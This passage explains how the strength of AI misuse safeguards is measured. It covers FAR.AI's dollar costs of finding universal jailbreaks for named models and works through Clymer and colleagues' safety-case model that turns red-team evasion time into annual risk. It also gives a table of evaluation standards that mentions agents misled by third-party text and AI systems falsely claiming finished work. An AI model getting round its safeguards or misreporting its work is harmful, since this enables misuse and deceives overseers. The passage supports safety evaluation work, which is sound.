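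FAR.AI measures effort in money. Its standard search cost about \$58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and \$278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI puts the cost for each at more than \$14,200. That lower limit applies only to FAR.AI's search, which used publicly documented techniques, so someone with a new idea might succeed for less.

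Effort figures still don't measure expected harm. Seven hours of work might deter a curious teenager but not somebody who has already spent months on a plan. As the institute notes, an answer that breaks the model's rules may also be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use.

### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer could turn effort into a risk estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than \$30,000, and they count only efforts of more than two weeks as attempts.

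The developer has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need to ask. A paid red team tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each member has gotten answered over time. A separate test estimates how much time an attacker would lose to account bans. The developer combines and extends these results to get $E(r)$, the total time needed to get around the safeguards for $r$ requests.

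The next step is to work out how this delay affects the chance of success. Let $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ be the probability that a novice succeeds after investing time $t$ with an assistant that has no safeguards, and let $Q$ be the number of requests the novice makes per day. The corresponding probability with safeguards, $p_{\text{post}}$, satisfies

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

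In other words, the novice makes the same progress but takes longer. The annual risk is

$$R=a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the expected damage per success, and $f_T$ describes how much time people are willing to invest. The developer calculates $R$ once with $p_{\text{post}}$ and once with $p_{\text{none}}$, the probability of success without the assistant. The difference between them is the risk that the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the risk without the assistant contains $p_{\text{pre}}$ where it should presumably have $p_{\text{none}}$.)

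Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year and each spends 60 days. The table gives invented values for the other inputs and shows where a developer would get real ones.

| Input | Example value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success | \$1 billion | Expert judgement |
| Time invested per attempt | 60 days | Expert judgement |
| Success without the assistant | 0.5% after 60 days | Expert judgement |
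| Success with an unprotected assistant | 1% after 30 days, 5% after 60 | Experts, using capability tests |
| Requests per day | 10 | Experts, using capability tests |
| Time to get around the safeguards | 30 days for 300 requests | Red team, with adjustments |

Without safeguards, the expected damage is 20 × \$1 billion × 5%, or \$1 billion a year. With safeguards, a novice spends 30 of the 60 days getting around them and makes only 30 days' progress. The chance of success falls to 1%, which reduces the expected damage to \$200 million. Without the assistant, the expected damage would be \$100 million, so the assistant adds \$100 million a year with safeguards and \$900 million without them.

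The red team's work supplies only the last row. If there were 200 attempts a year instead of 20, the added risk with safeguards would be \$1 billion. If the chance of success without the assistant were 0.9% instead of 0.5%, the added risk would be only \$20 million. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but they think an uncertain model is generally better than none.

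A developer can compare two sets of safeguards more reliably than it can estimate the totals, because the number of attempts and the damage per success multiply both figures and cancel in the ratio. In the example, safeguards remove eight ninths of the added risk whether there are 20 attempts a year or 200.

Clymer and colleagues try to make the remaining errors overstate the risk rather than understate it. The red team should be more skilled than the average novice and have at least the same resources. Its members earn more by succeeding, own no shares in the company, and may tackle the easiest requests first. These choices should make the measured evasion time too short, and therefore the estimated risk too high. The risk could still be underestimated if an expert underestimates the number of attempts.

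That number plays the same role as an exposure model. The safety case limits what each attacker can do and weights the result by how many attackers there are and how long they persist. Engineers can take the frequency of cut-ins from traffic recordings, but the frequencies in the safety case come from asking experts. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, but a widely shared jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

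The safety case does account for attackers sharing jailbreaks that weaken the safeguards. The red team keeps testing after release and looks for new methods online, as an attacker would, and the developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In a simulation with example values, the risk took three months to pass the permitted level after a universal jailbreak suddenly became available to everyone. Correcting the deployment within a month is fast enough in that case because each attempt to cause harm takes so long. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

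The comparison also depends on what other models are available. If novices can get the same help from a competitor's poorly protected assistant, $p_{\text{none}}$ is higher and the developer's assistant adds less risk. A developer's safety case could therefore improve because a competitor was careless, even though the public is no safer.

### Matching the standard to the failure

The choice between weighting by natural frequency and assuming a worst-case adversary depends mainly on whether anyone who can influence the input wants the failure to happen. The same failure can require both approaches. For example, a chatbot may reveal a customer's address by accident or because someone has worked out how to obtain it. Testers would need a failure rate for ordinary conversations and a separate measure of the effort an attacker needs, since an average over all conversations would hide the attack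 among millions of harmless ones.

| Failure | Standard | Evidence | Permissible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash in ordinary traffic | Natural frequency | Weighted simulation with a checked traffic model | A crash rate for the roads and conditions modelled |
| Crash in a foreseeable but rare situation | Competence throughout the scenario | Repeated runs of cases spread across the scenario | The car avoided a crash in the cases tested, and in similar ones if the assumption about neighbouring cases holds |
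| Deliberate obstruction of a car | Limited adversary | Staged trials on a closed track | How the car responds to the behaviour tried, with no rate |
| False claim of finished work | Natural frequency | Replayed conversations and a checked judge | A rate for recent kinds of use, or an upper limit if no failures appear |
| Help for a novice planning serious harm | Limited adversary | Red-team time or cost, plus expert estimates of attempts and damage | The effort needed with the methods tried, and an annual risk that depends on the experts' estimates |
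| Misuse by a skilled and persistent attacker | Worst-case adversary | Any confirmed failure | The failure is possible; an unsuccessful search doesn't show that it is impossible |
| Agent misled by text from a third party | Worst-case adversary | A check of what the agent can do without approval | A limit on the damage, provided the restrictions hold |
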